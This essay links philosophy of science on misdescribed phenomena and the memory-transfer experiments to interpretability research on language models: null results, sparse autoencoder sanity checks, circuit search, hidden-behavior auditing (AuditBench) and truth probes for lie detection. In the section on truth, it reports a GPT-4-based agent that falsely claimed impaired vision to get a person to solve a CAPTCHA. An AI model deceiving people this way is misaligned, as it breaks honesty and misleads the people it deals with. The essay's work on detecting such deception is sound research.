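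The two claims need different evidence. A trial of intravenous curcumin could support the claim about the chemical, but not the claim about food. The comparisons differ too, since one is between people who eat turmeric and people who don't, and the other is between cells with and without curcumin. The cell studies also leave the original correlation unexplained.

One could object that "a chemical in turmeric" is only a more technical way of saying "turmeric". Colaço replies that this depends on which features people would be willing to give up, and recommends asking them. He grants that their answers might be unclear, so he calls his examples "candidate cases". Whether a difference is manifest therefore depends partly on who wants the explanation. A pharmacologist looking for a cancer drug doesn't need the claim to mention diet, but diet is the only part that matters to someone who drinks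 turmeric tea instead of seeing a doctor. This makes the test less objective than it appears. But the point about evidence doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and it is enough to show that there are two claims to check.

A second example comes from the philosopher Helen Longino's analysis of research on sex differences. Scientists wanted to explain why men are supposedly more aggressive than women, and by "aggressive" they also meant assertive, independent and even intelligent. They altered hormone levels in rodents and measured how much the animals fought. Some then treated the results as an explanation of human social roles. Critics could accept that hormones affect fighting in rodents and still deny that this explained the human differences.

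To find either mistake, someone had to compare what the studies explained with what people had set out to explain. Better checks on the experiments would not have exposed it, since the studies of cells and rodents may have been sound. Colaço adds that a person could also make the switch on purpose, replacing a controversial claim with a duller one that is easier to explain while keeping the exciting label. Companies that sell turmeric tea, for example, have a motive to do this.

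### Changing the target openly

Beadle and Tatum also set out to explain one thing and shifted to another, but they knew it and said so. Colaço does not object to such recognized changes, which he considers one way science makes progress.

In *What exactly is stabilized when phenomena are stabilized?*, Feest (2009) distinguishes surface phenomena, which are patterns in data, from hidden phenomena, which are the underlying regularities that explain those patterns. For example, people remember a telephone number better as 661-8-400 than as seven separate digits, which psychologists call the chunking effect. To show that the effect is robust, psychologists have to repeat the experiment with other materials, such as words. But an improvement with words might be a different effect. To decide, they have to ask whether the same mental process produces both results, and their evidence for that process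 comes from chunking experiments.

Feest argues that this need not be circular. If a second task that demands attention greatly reduces chunking, psychologists may suspect that chunking belongs with attention rather than memory. If patients with memory impairments do well on some chunking tasks and badly on others, there may be two effects. In both cases, researchers use the surface pattern to investigate the hidden process and then use what they learn to reclassify the pattern. Feest concludes that they stabilize the fit between the pattern and the process. On this view, changing the description of a phenomenon in response to work on explaining it is a normal part of research. In a later paper, Feest goes further and argues that the main aim of experiments in the cognitive and behavioral sciences is description and exploration, not explanation.

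Sullivan (2016), in *Construct Stabilization and the Unity of the Mind-Brain Sciences*, is less confident that researchers make the necessary adjustments. A construct, such as "spatial memory", is a concept researchers use to group instances of a capacity. To stabilize it, they should keep asking which phenomena belong together, which experiments produce them, whether those experiments are adequate, and whether the results give reason to revise the construct. Researchers in different laboratories also have to agree on when two tasks measure the same capacity.

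Sullivan's example is the water maze, a pool in which a rat has to find a hidden target. Richard Morris designed it to study place learning, which researchers attributed to the hippocampus. In 1990 Morris and two colleagues reported that rats with a damaged hippocampus could still succeed in the maze. A 1995 study indicated that blocking NMDA receptors probably disrupts both spatial and nonspatial parts of the task. The maze therefore seems to involve several capacities. Sullivan complains that neurobiologists who used it to study cells and molecules overlooked this, and that it is unclear what their explanations of "spatial memory" explain.

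This fits Colaço's three conditions well. The neurobiologists wanted to explain spatial memory but explained how rats perform in a particular pool, and they kept the original name. Colaço says his analysis supports this part of Sullivan's.

### The memory-transfer experiments

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and keep a phenomenon they should drop. In 1955 the psychologists Robert Thompson and James McConnell reported that they had conditioned planarians, small flatworms with simple brains. As Colaço describes it, they shone a light on each worm for three seconds and gave it a shock during the last second. The worms came to react more often in the first two seconds, before the shock. Worms that received only the light, only the shock or neither showed no significant increase.

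A planarian cut in half grows into two whole worms. McConnell and his colleagues found that both new worms reacted to the light, even the one that had grown a new brain. McConnell inferred that memories lie throughout the body and might pass from one animal to another. Since hungry planarians eat each other, he fed trained worms to untrained ones. On their first day of training, these cannibals did significantly better than cannibals that had eaten untrained worms. In 1962 he described this as a transfer of learning.

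Other researchers soon found problems. Edward Bennett and Melvin Calvin could not get planarians to learn at all. Another group found that light alone made the worms more reactive. This suggested sensitization, a general increase in responsiveness that requires no association between light and shock. A third group fed the cannibals worms that had received shocks but no training, and got results like McConnell's.

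Supporters turned to rats, because nobody doubted that rats can learn. Allan Jacobson's laboratory trained rats to approach a food bowl when they heard a click, then injected material from their brains into untrained rats. The untrained rats also began to approach the bowl. According to Science News' *Claim of memory transfer made 50 years ago*, scientists from eight laboratories tried to repeat this kind of result. In 1966 researchers from several laboratories jointly reported 18 experiments with no sign of transfer, though they advised against giving up so early.

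Fjerdingstad's laboratory trained some rats to go toward light and others toward darkness. Rats given brain extract from light-trained donors should have been quicker to learn to choose light. Instead, they were quicker to learn to choose darkness, while rats given extract from dark-trained donors were quicker to learn to choose light. The researchers improved their methods and got the same reversal. They still reported a transfer effect, with some reservation, and suggested that individual differences or inhibitory effects had reversed it. Frank Rosenblatt, who had replicated Jacobson's experiment, thought the injection had "taken" in some rats and not in others.

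Such explanations made memory transfer compatible with an improvement, a decline or no change. A fixed description can therefore be as hard to refute as one that keeps changing.

Georges Ungar came closest to finding a mechanism. Rats and mice normally prefer the dark, but Ungar gave them shocks there until they avoided it. When he injected extracts from their brains into untrained animals, the untrained animals avoided the dark too. Using 4,000 animals, he isolated a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, and named it scotophobin, from the Greek for "fear of the dark". According to Science News' *Learning and memory transfer*, a researcher injected a synthetic version into hundreds of goldfish, which showed a fear of the dark only briefly.

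Ungar's 1972 paper appeared with a commentary by one of its reviewers, Walter Stewart. Stewart accepted that the synthesis was essentially sound but thought the conclusions were more likely false than true, and he asked whether other laboratories could repeat the behavioral result. Ungar never found a procedure that worked consistently. Critics later suggested that the injected animals were showing a stress reaction rather than a learned association.

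Colaço counts this as another unnoticed change of target. Ungar began by asking why learned associations transfer and ended by explaining why animals behaved differently after an injection. He made both mistakes, because he explained something new and kept calling it memory transfer. Colaço suggests that if Ungar had openly redescribed the phenomenon, he might now be known as a pioneer in the study of how peptides carry signals in the brain.

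### Whether anyone disproved memory transfer

Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, sociologists of science, argue that memory transfer was "never quite disproved". They examined three critical papers that seemed decisive at the time. Bennett and Calvin's failure concerned only flatworms, the 18 failed experiments concerned Jacobson's method, and Stewart's doubts concerned Ungar. A determined supporter could explain each one away. Collins and Pinch conclude that scientists dropped the subject because they tired of it, found better problems and stopped trusting the main experimenters.

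Colaço agrees that no single criticism applied to every experiment, but denies that one had to. Suppose you believe a vase is red because it looks red, then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The vase may still be red, but its appearance no longer gives you a good reason to think so. Critics similarly undercut the evidence from each major memory-transfer experiment in turn, until no experiment gave a good reason to believe in the phenomenon as its supporters described it.

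This is a good reply to Collins and Pinch, but it may not establish as much as Colaço wants. Someone who learns about the lamp should suspend judgment about the vase. By the standard Colaço later applied to long-term potentiation, rejecting a description requires evidence that the features it describes do not occur under the conditions it lists. The failed repetitions provided such evidence, if the researchers had really reproduced the conditions, but the alternative explanations, such as sensitization, did not.

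Supporters of transfer blamed the failed replications on how the experiments were done. Ungar dismissed the 18 failures because those researchers had not concentrated peptides, and Fjerdingstad's group said that critics had neglected variables that seemed trivial. Feest credits Collins with identifying the general difficulty of telling a proper repetition with a negative result from a botched one. In 1971 David Krech and Bennett asked supporters for a procedure that would work for any qualified experimenter. That seems fair, because if transfer needs conditions beyond those in the description, the description is incomplete and its defenders should complete it. Supporters could also have narrowed the description, for example to one species or one kind of training, but Colaço reports that they never tested whether a narrower version held.

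Recent work has reopened the question of whether McConnell's planarians learned. Collins and Pinch set aside Bennett and Calvin's failure because planarians later turned out to be able to learn, and Colaço also accepted in 2018 that they can. *Are Memories Transferable — or Edible?* (Evans 2026) reports that Sam Gershman's laboratory at Harvard could not condition planarians to respond to light. His team closely followed the protocol of one of McConnell's students and tried about 12 strains, including worms from the Michigan waters where McConnell had collected his. At least 36 laboratories reported success in McConnell's era, but Maddie Snyder, a member of Gershman's team, suspects that the earlier researchers sometimes counted an ordinary turn as the sharp contraction they were looking for. Gershman's result doesn't show that planarians can learn nothing, but if McConnell's donors had not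 learned to associate light with shock, they had no such memory to transfer.

Experiments on other animals have given positive results. In 2018 David Glanzman injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones and transferred a heightened response to shock. In 2021 Coleen Murphy found that roundworms avoid a harmful bacterium after eating or swimming in the ground-up remains of worms that had learned to avoid it. Evans concludes that McConnell may have been right about worm memory but studied the wrong kind of worm.

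That is too generous in the case of the slugs. Glanzman transferred sensitization, which critics in the 1960s had offered as an alternative to the transfer of learned associations, so his result is not evidence that learned associations transfer. Murphy's result is closer to McConnell's claim because the avoidance concerns a particular bacterium, but it needs its own description, with its own conditions. Anyone who calls both results "memory transfer" and credits them to McConnell risks changing the target again without noticing.

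### Telling progress from evasion

It makes more sense to ask what a good redescription has to do than to ban redescription. A ban would have ruled out Beadle and Tatum's work, and memory transfer would still have been unfalsifiable.

Researchers should announce when a redescription changes what they are trying to explain. This follows directly from Colaço's account, and he recommends that they keep track of how they describe their target as a project goes on. Announcing the change lets other people check whether the explanation still answers their question, though it doesn't make the new description correct.

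The system's behavior should also support the new description, independently of the proposed mechanism. Colaço defends this requirement, arguing that discrepant mechanisms alone do not justify a new characterization. The requirement rules out describing the radio as a hum suppressor, because the only evidence for that description is what happens when someone removes the resistor.

A good redescription predicts something that researchers have not yet observed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged changes to theories by a similar requirement, and applying it to descriptions of phenomena is an inference from his view. Testing new predictions guards against luck, because a description that matched by accident has only a 5 percent chance of matching again in fresh data. It also makes it possible for a redescription to fail, as the description of Broca's aphasia as a loss of syntax did when patients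 could still judge whether sentences were grammatical.

The new description should account for the observations that supported the old one, or explain why they were misleading. Colaço objects to the turmeric explanation because it leaves the correlation with diet unexplained, but he doesn't turn this objection into a general rule. Someone who discards a phenomenon altogether can meet the requirement by explaining each observation separately, as critics of memory transfer did when they attributed the results of one experiment to sensitization and those of another to stress.

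Finally, someone should remain responsible for the original question, or researchers should say openly that nobody is. This recommendation is an inference from cases such as the work on *Neurospora*, where researchers successfully pursued a new question but left the old one about development unanswered. Colaço, Feest and Sullivan do not propose it.

| Test | Beadle and Tatum's move from visible traits to reactions | The move from turmeric in food to curcumin in cells |
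|---|---|---|
| Researchers announce the change | Yes | Some do, but many articles still present the cell studies as an explanation of diet |
| Behavior supports the new description | Yes, mutants grow with a supplement and not without it | Yes, for cells in a dish |
| It predicts something new | Yes, each defect should trace to a single gene | Yes, curcumin that reaches a tumor should slow it |
| It accounts for the old observations | In part, since it explains a missing eye pigment but not how an eye forms | No, the correlation with diet remains |
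| Someone keeps the original question | Yes, embryologists still studied development | Yes, some researchers ask whether an oral dose works |

Counting how many of these tests a case passes is a poor way to use them, because the turmeric case passes most of them. Its failures are more informative. They count against using the claim about curcumin to explain the effects of food, but not against the claim itself. Similarly, a description can be true even if everyone has abandoned the question that led to it. Independent support and new predictions rebut the charge that no search can fail, while the other tests mainly protect people who still want an answer to the original question.

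## How strongly a failed search counts against a category

Even when a search can fail, researchers have to decide how much a failure proves. If they look inside a language model for a direction that encodes which language a sentence is in and find none, they could draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What that might look like |
|---|---|---|
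| The method missed the mechanism | The method also misses mechanisms that are known to exist | It fails to find a language direction that researchers built into a test network |
| No single clean part does the job | Several parts together account for the behavior | Removing any one of four directions changes little, but removing all four makes the network mix up languages |
| The category is wrong | The behavior does not fit the description | A French question that ends with an English quotation gets an English answer |

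These situations are easy to confuse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, points out that removing a component can leave behavior unchanged because other pathways compensate.

### A worked example with probabilities

Call the chance that a method finds a clean mechanism when there is one its sensitivity, *s*. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the chance that it reports one when there is none. If *p* is the probability of a clean mechanism before the search, Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a null result:

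*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

In this example, which uses invented figures, a clean mechanism is as likely to exist as not before the search, and the method has a false-positive rate of 10 percent. If the method finds a real mechanism 60 percent of the time, the probability that a failed search missed one is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.45), or about 31 percent. If it finds one 95 percent of the time, that probability is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.45), or about 5 percent.

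A null result from a second method with 60 percent sensitivity would lower the 31 percent to about 16 percent, but only if the two methods tend to miss different things. Two methods that look for a single direction will both miss a mechanism that takes some other form.

Even the 5 percent figure does not show that anyone misdescribed the behavior. "No clean mechanism" covers two possibilities: the description is right but many parts share the work, or the description is wrong. Suppose that before the search these had probabilities of 40 and 10 percent, and that a misdescribed behavior has no clean mechanism. A null result is equally likely in both cases, so it cannot favor one over the other. A test of the behavior can. Suppose researchers run one that has an 80 percent chance of contradicting a wrong description and a 10 percent chance of seeming to contradict a right one, and it does contradict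 the description:

| Possibility | Before the search | After the null result | After the behavioral test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right description, clean mechanism | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Right description, many parts | 40% | 76% | 33% |
| Wrong description | 10% | 19% | 65% |

The null result nearly doubles the probability that the description is wrong, but the rival explanation is still four times as likely, as it was at the start. The behavioral test changes that ratio, but more searches for a clean part would not.

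The example also ignores the possibility that a misdescribed behavior has a clean mechanism. A network that continues in whatever language came last might have a clear language direction, and researchers who found it could go on wrongly believing that the network answers in the language of the question.

### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can measure a method's sensitivity with a positive control, which is a test on a system where they have planted known mechanisms. They can't measure it on the category they are studying, because they don't know the right answer there.

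Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to write each activation of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its users hope these directions, called features, are the ones the larger network uses. The researchers created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on the activations and counted how many of the planted directions each one recovered.

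When all the planted directions were equally common, one kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them and the other three kinds recovered almost none. In a more realistic version, some directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. The best autoencoder then recovered 43 percent of the directions, and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent. All four still reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, so someone without the list of planted directions might have thought they were working well.

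If we treat these recovery rates as sensitivities and keep the other figures from the example, a null result from the best autoencoder lowers the probability of a clean mechanism only from 50 to 39 percent. At 8 percent sensitivity, the probability stays at about 50, so the null result provides almost no evidence. The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common directions, so a category that matters in rare situations needs its own sensitivity figure rather than these averages.

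Misses are also the main problem in searches for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that reproduce a behavior. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three search methods on 16 small networks with planted circuits. Missed connections made up between 72 and 81 percent of the methods' errors, and wrongly included connections made up the rest.

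A more thorough search may not fix this, because it could find the right circuit and reject it on the basis of a misleading score. To score a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the network and check whether the output stays the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that this also changes the inputs to the circuit. They compared circuits of equal size that four search methods had found in language models. In 13 to 24 percent of the pairs, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better standard score. In some tests with planted mechanisms, a worse circuit scored better than the real one.

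Planted mechanisms may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviors. An automated investigator had more success with models trained on synthetic documents than with models trained on demonstrations. A sensitivity figure from one kind of planting therefore may not hold for another, let alone for behavior that nobody planted.

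A control run in the same network and at the same place as the search helps show how much a failure counts against the category. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test of whether a direction lies in the part of a model's activation space that carries moral content. Just before one model began its reply, directions already known to carry moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions could reach about 0.56. The activations there varied in effectively 14.7 dimensions, and the moral part took up three, so a typical random direction would score about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, by chance. Because the test could not tell moral directions from random ones at that point, a low score there was not evidence that a direction lay outside the moral part.

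Controls can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used a control that removed a direction that should have helped a model predict a particular concept. At two layers of a small model, this worked as intended, and the test under study detected the removal 79 and 100 percent of the time. At one layer of a larger model, removing the direction usually harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions, so the control had failed and gave no usable estimate of the test's sensitivity there.

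### Too many explanations

A method can also succeed too easily. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity with a standard analysis, because they had run so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of artificial networks with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with some components frozen at random values scored nearly as well on standard tests as fully trained ones, including 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their features seemed.

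False positives weaken null results as well as successes. Suppose a method has 95 percent sensitivity but reports a clean mechanism 80 percent of the time when there is none. Starting from even odds, a success raises the probability of a clean mechanism only to 54 percent. A null result lowers it to 20 percent, compared with about 5 percent if the method had no false positives.

Several explanations can also pass every test on the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations.

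They first ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of those 85, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activity. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

Then they worked in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and looked for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activity with activity from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

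Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which learn many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues rightly say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show that it does.

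Work on real language models suggests that some of the variety is superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but this is weak evidence of two mechanisms, because repeated searches with equally common words also gave different circuits, and circuits found with one set of words usually worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the word sets kept at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

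Their conclusion that there is no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms is itself a null result, but they supported it better than most null results are supported. They trained small networks to follow two rules, confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the networks, and showed that their tests detected the difference. They also calculated that their comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This is good evidence against splitting copying into two phenomena at the level of whole components, though there could still be finer differences within a component.

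### Features that split

Sparse autoencoders raise a related problem, because the user chooses how many features to look for. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic found that a small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger autoencoder trained on the same network had three, an effect called feature splitting. One responded mainly to the letters, another to the digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text.

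A search for *the* base64 feature would therefore succeed with the small autoencoder and fail with the large one, even though both are applied to the same network. Failing to find a single feature may show only that the analysis was too fine, so it is weak evidence that a category is wrong. Finding three features is also weak evidence that there are three phenomena, for the reasons Colaço gave about discrepant mechanisms.

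Features can also change from one training run to the next, even when the number of features stays fixed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that on average 47 of an autoencoder's 50 most important features had no match in a second run. They traced this to a few extremely large activations, which can place up to 99.9 percent of the variation along one direction. Each run rebuilt that direction from a different set of features. When they handled the direction separately, the share of top features that appeared in both runs rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Much of this disagreement therefore came from the tool and could be removed by improving it. Feature splitting is different, because each list of features may be accurate at its own level of detail.

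### Whether to expect a single decomposition

Feature splitting is a problem mainly for someone who expects one correct list of features. Williams and colleagues argue against what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition. They say researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level of the mechanism. Similarly, someone who wants to control a network's output may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to know how it generalizes.

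This answers feature splitting well, because "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be accurate, just as "cell" and "molecule" can. It answers the XOR results less well, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of explanation fixed and still found different algorithms for the same network at the same level.

Others defend a single target. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalizes has learned some structure in the world, and that its computations are themselves an explanation of its behavior. On their account, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This standard is stricter than requiring a circuit to work on its own, so it might rule out many of the 85 XOR circuits. It seems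 less likely to decide between the two algorithms, because the perfect matches for both already passed tests on the network's internal activity.

Safety is a more practical reason to want more than a useful decomposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that interpretability could reveal whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. To do that, an analysis has to hold for inputs unlike those used to develop it. One early result from the study is encouraging, since features learned only from text also responded to images. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that monitoring and steering methods can get much worse when the inputs change. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the possibility that a variable researchers locate in a network exists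 only for the narrow range of inputs they used to find it.

Two explanations that fit all the known data equally well can make completely different predictions about new cases, so an engineer who relies on one to monitor a model has to care which is right, even if both were useful in the laboratory. This is a strong objection to judging explanations only by their usefulness so far. But it supports only a demand for decompositions that hold in new situations, and more than one might do so. Williams and colleagues could accept that demand, since they already count prediction among the aims of a decomposition.

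### Concept frustration

Most of these methods start with a category and look for its mechanism. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect when a list of categories is missing one. They imagine a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The traveler expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean brings the traveler closer to both poles at once. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the traveler adds a third, depth.

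To look for such contradictions in a network, the researchers first train a simple model to predict an outcome from concepts that people have labeled. This gives a direction in the network's activations for each known concept. They also train a sparse autoencoder on the same activations, which supplies directions without labels. For two known concepts and one unlabeled direction, they calculate three similarities, each between −1 and 1:

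- *z*, between the two known concepts
- *s*₁, between one known concept and the unlabeled direction
- *s*₂, between the other known concept and the unlabeled direction

The three are "frustrated" if *z* and the product *s*₁*s*₂ have opposite signs. For example, the two distances and depth might have *z* = −0.2, *s*₁ = −0.6 and *s*₂ = −0.5. The product is then 0.30, so the three are frustrated. The frustration score for a pair of known concepts is the largest absolute value of *s*₁*s*₂ among all the unlabeled directions that conflict with the pair.

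The similarities count only differences that matter for the outcome. If **u** and **v** are two directions, their similarity is

**u**ᵀ*F***v** / √(**u**ᵀ*F***u** × **v**ᵀ*F***v**)

where *F* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)**gg**ᵀ over a set of activations. Here *p* is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the outcome, and **g** shows how its prediction responds to a small change in the activation. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the classifier is undecided, and the researchers average only over activations near that point. Averaging is essential. At a single activation every similarity would be exactly 1 or −1, and the signs could never conflict.

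The score worked as intended in simulations where the researchers knew whether a concept was missing. It was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (*p* = 0.005), while a version that used ordinary similarity showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.12). In 600 other artificial datasets, a frustrating hidden concept made models that relied on the known concepts less accurate.

The researchers then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both rise with intensity. A model that used only positive and negative sentiment had a higher frustration score than one that also used intensity. The second task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, where adding the concept of a solid wing pattern reduced the frustration between white upperparts and a gull-like shape.

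The evidence from the real tasks is weak. Both comparisons gave *p* = 0.0488, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. They came from ten rounds of training on overlapping parts of the same data, so the rounds were not independent. The researchers also chose the missing concept in advance because it formed a frustrating trio with the other two. They showed that adding a known missing concept lowers the score, which is a useful positive control, but they did not discover a concept that nobody had thought of.

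Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes simple linear relationships, that the score depends on the single most frustrating direction, and that the classifier behind *F* is very simple. The score also depends on the autoencoder, which may not have recovered the missing concept. So a low score could be another null result from an insensitive method.

A high score would give researchers a reason to suspect that their list of concepts is incomplete, and a direction to examine. They would still have to work out what that direction represents and test the new description against behavior. The old concepts might not need to change. For example, positive and negative sentiment are still good categories after someone adds intensity.

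## Truth in language models

Language models sometimes state falsehoods even though they apparently have the information to recognize them as false. OpenAI reported that an agent based on its model GPT-4 told a person it had impaired vision so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. The agent had written in its working notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot. If researchers could find the part of a network that carries information about whether a statement is true, they might catch such cases by comparing that part's activity with what the model writes.

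### The claim of a truth direction

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of a Facebook language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe the data as 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya." Azaria and Mitchell trained the probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, where they did fairly well.

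Later that year, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that large enough models have a single direction for truth. They studied Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements that the models had very likely learned. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones. Then they added this direction to a model's activations for false statements about Spanish words and asked the model whether each statement was true.

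Let *D* be the average probability of the answer "true" minus that of "false". They measured the effect of steering as

(*D* after steering − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. For example, if *D* is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the −0.6 to 0.59, the effect is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. These three values of *D* are invented, but 0.85 was the actual effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. A direction from a standard trained probe classified the Spanish statements about as accurately, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52.

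Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the direction only tracked how probable a text is. A negated statement can be probable but false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most likely country. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on negated statements. Yet steering with the difference of means between probable and improbable text had an effect of 0.70, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. A large steering effect is therefore weak evidence about what a direction represents.

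Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, demonstrated one way a network trained to predict text could learn to separate truth from falsehood. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. If language models work like this, the truth direction depends on which statements appear together in the training text, so a popular error that usually appears among true statements might be encoded as true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used uncontroversial statements, they cannot tell truth from what people commonly believe.

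### Why the probes failed on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes using a larger Llama model. At the three layers they tested, probes trained on other subjects classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about science correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. After they added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated science statements rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

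They had similar trouble with a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe assigns them the probabilities *p* and *q*, training minimizes the average of

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. But a probe can make both terms small without any information about truth, by giving 0.97 to every affirmative statement and 0.03 to every negated one, for a total of 0.0009. At one layer, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes averaged 0.968 on affirmative statements and 0.035 on negated ones, and were right only 55 percent of the time.

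Burns and colleagues had a step to prevent this, which failed here, though a better one might work. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that consistency alone cannot single out truth. For any property, the probability that a statement has it and the probability that it doesn't add up to 1, and this includes properties such as being both true and commonly believed.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements and fixed it. They found that two directions separate true from false statements. The first tracks truth, and the second tracks truth combined with polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). A true affirmative statement and a false negated one therefore lie on the same side along the second direction.

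For example, suppose the two directions are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. Each activation, measured from the average, can then be written as a pair of numbers, the first for truth and the second for truth combined with polarity. A difference of means from affirmative statements alone points along (1, 2), so the probe adds the first number to twice the second.

| Statement | Activation | Score from the affirmative probe | Score from a probe trained on both kinds |
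|---|---|---|---|
| True: "Berlin is the capital of Germany" | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| False: "Berlin is the capital of France" | (−1, −2) | −1 − 4 = −5 | −1 |
| True: "Berlin is not the capital of France" | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| False: "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" | (−1, 2) | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gives true negated statements a negative score, so it classifies them as false. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second number averages out. The difference of means then points along (1, 0), and the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

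The example also fits something Marks and Tegmark had noticed. If the two directions have lengths *a* and *b*, the cosine of the angle between the affirmative and the negated difference of means is

(*a*² − *b*²) / (*a*² + *b*²)

The value here is −0.6. It approaches −1 when *b* is much larger, equals 0 when the lengths are the same, and approaches 1 when *a* is much larger. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and then in roughly the same direction in later layers, as one would expect if the polarity component faded as the network processed the sentence.

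According to *Truth is Universal*, the two directions appear in models from both the Llama and Gemma families. A detector built on them classified simple statements with 94 percent accuracy. In more realistic scenarios, it recognized 95 percent of the lies and honest answers, compared with 79 percent for an ordinary probe. A reader asked Bürger whether the truth direction might mix truth with something else, such as the language of the text, and so fail on French. Bürger replied that nobody could test every such change, but that the direction had still worked under several.

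Levinstein and Herrmann had inferred that the probes were probably finding something other than truth. They were partly right, because the probes tracked a mixture that included truth. To correct the mistake, researchers had to analyze the signal more finely and use better training data. They could keep their description of what the network distinguishes, because "Berlin is not the capital of France" is true in the sense they had started with.

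### More capable models and later layers

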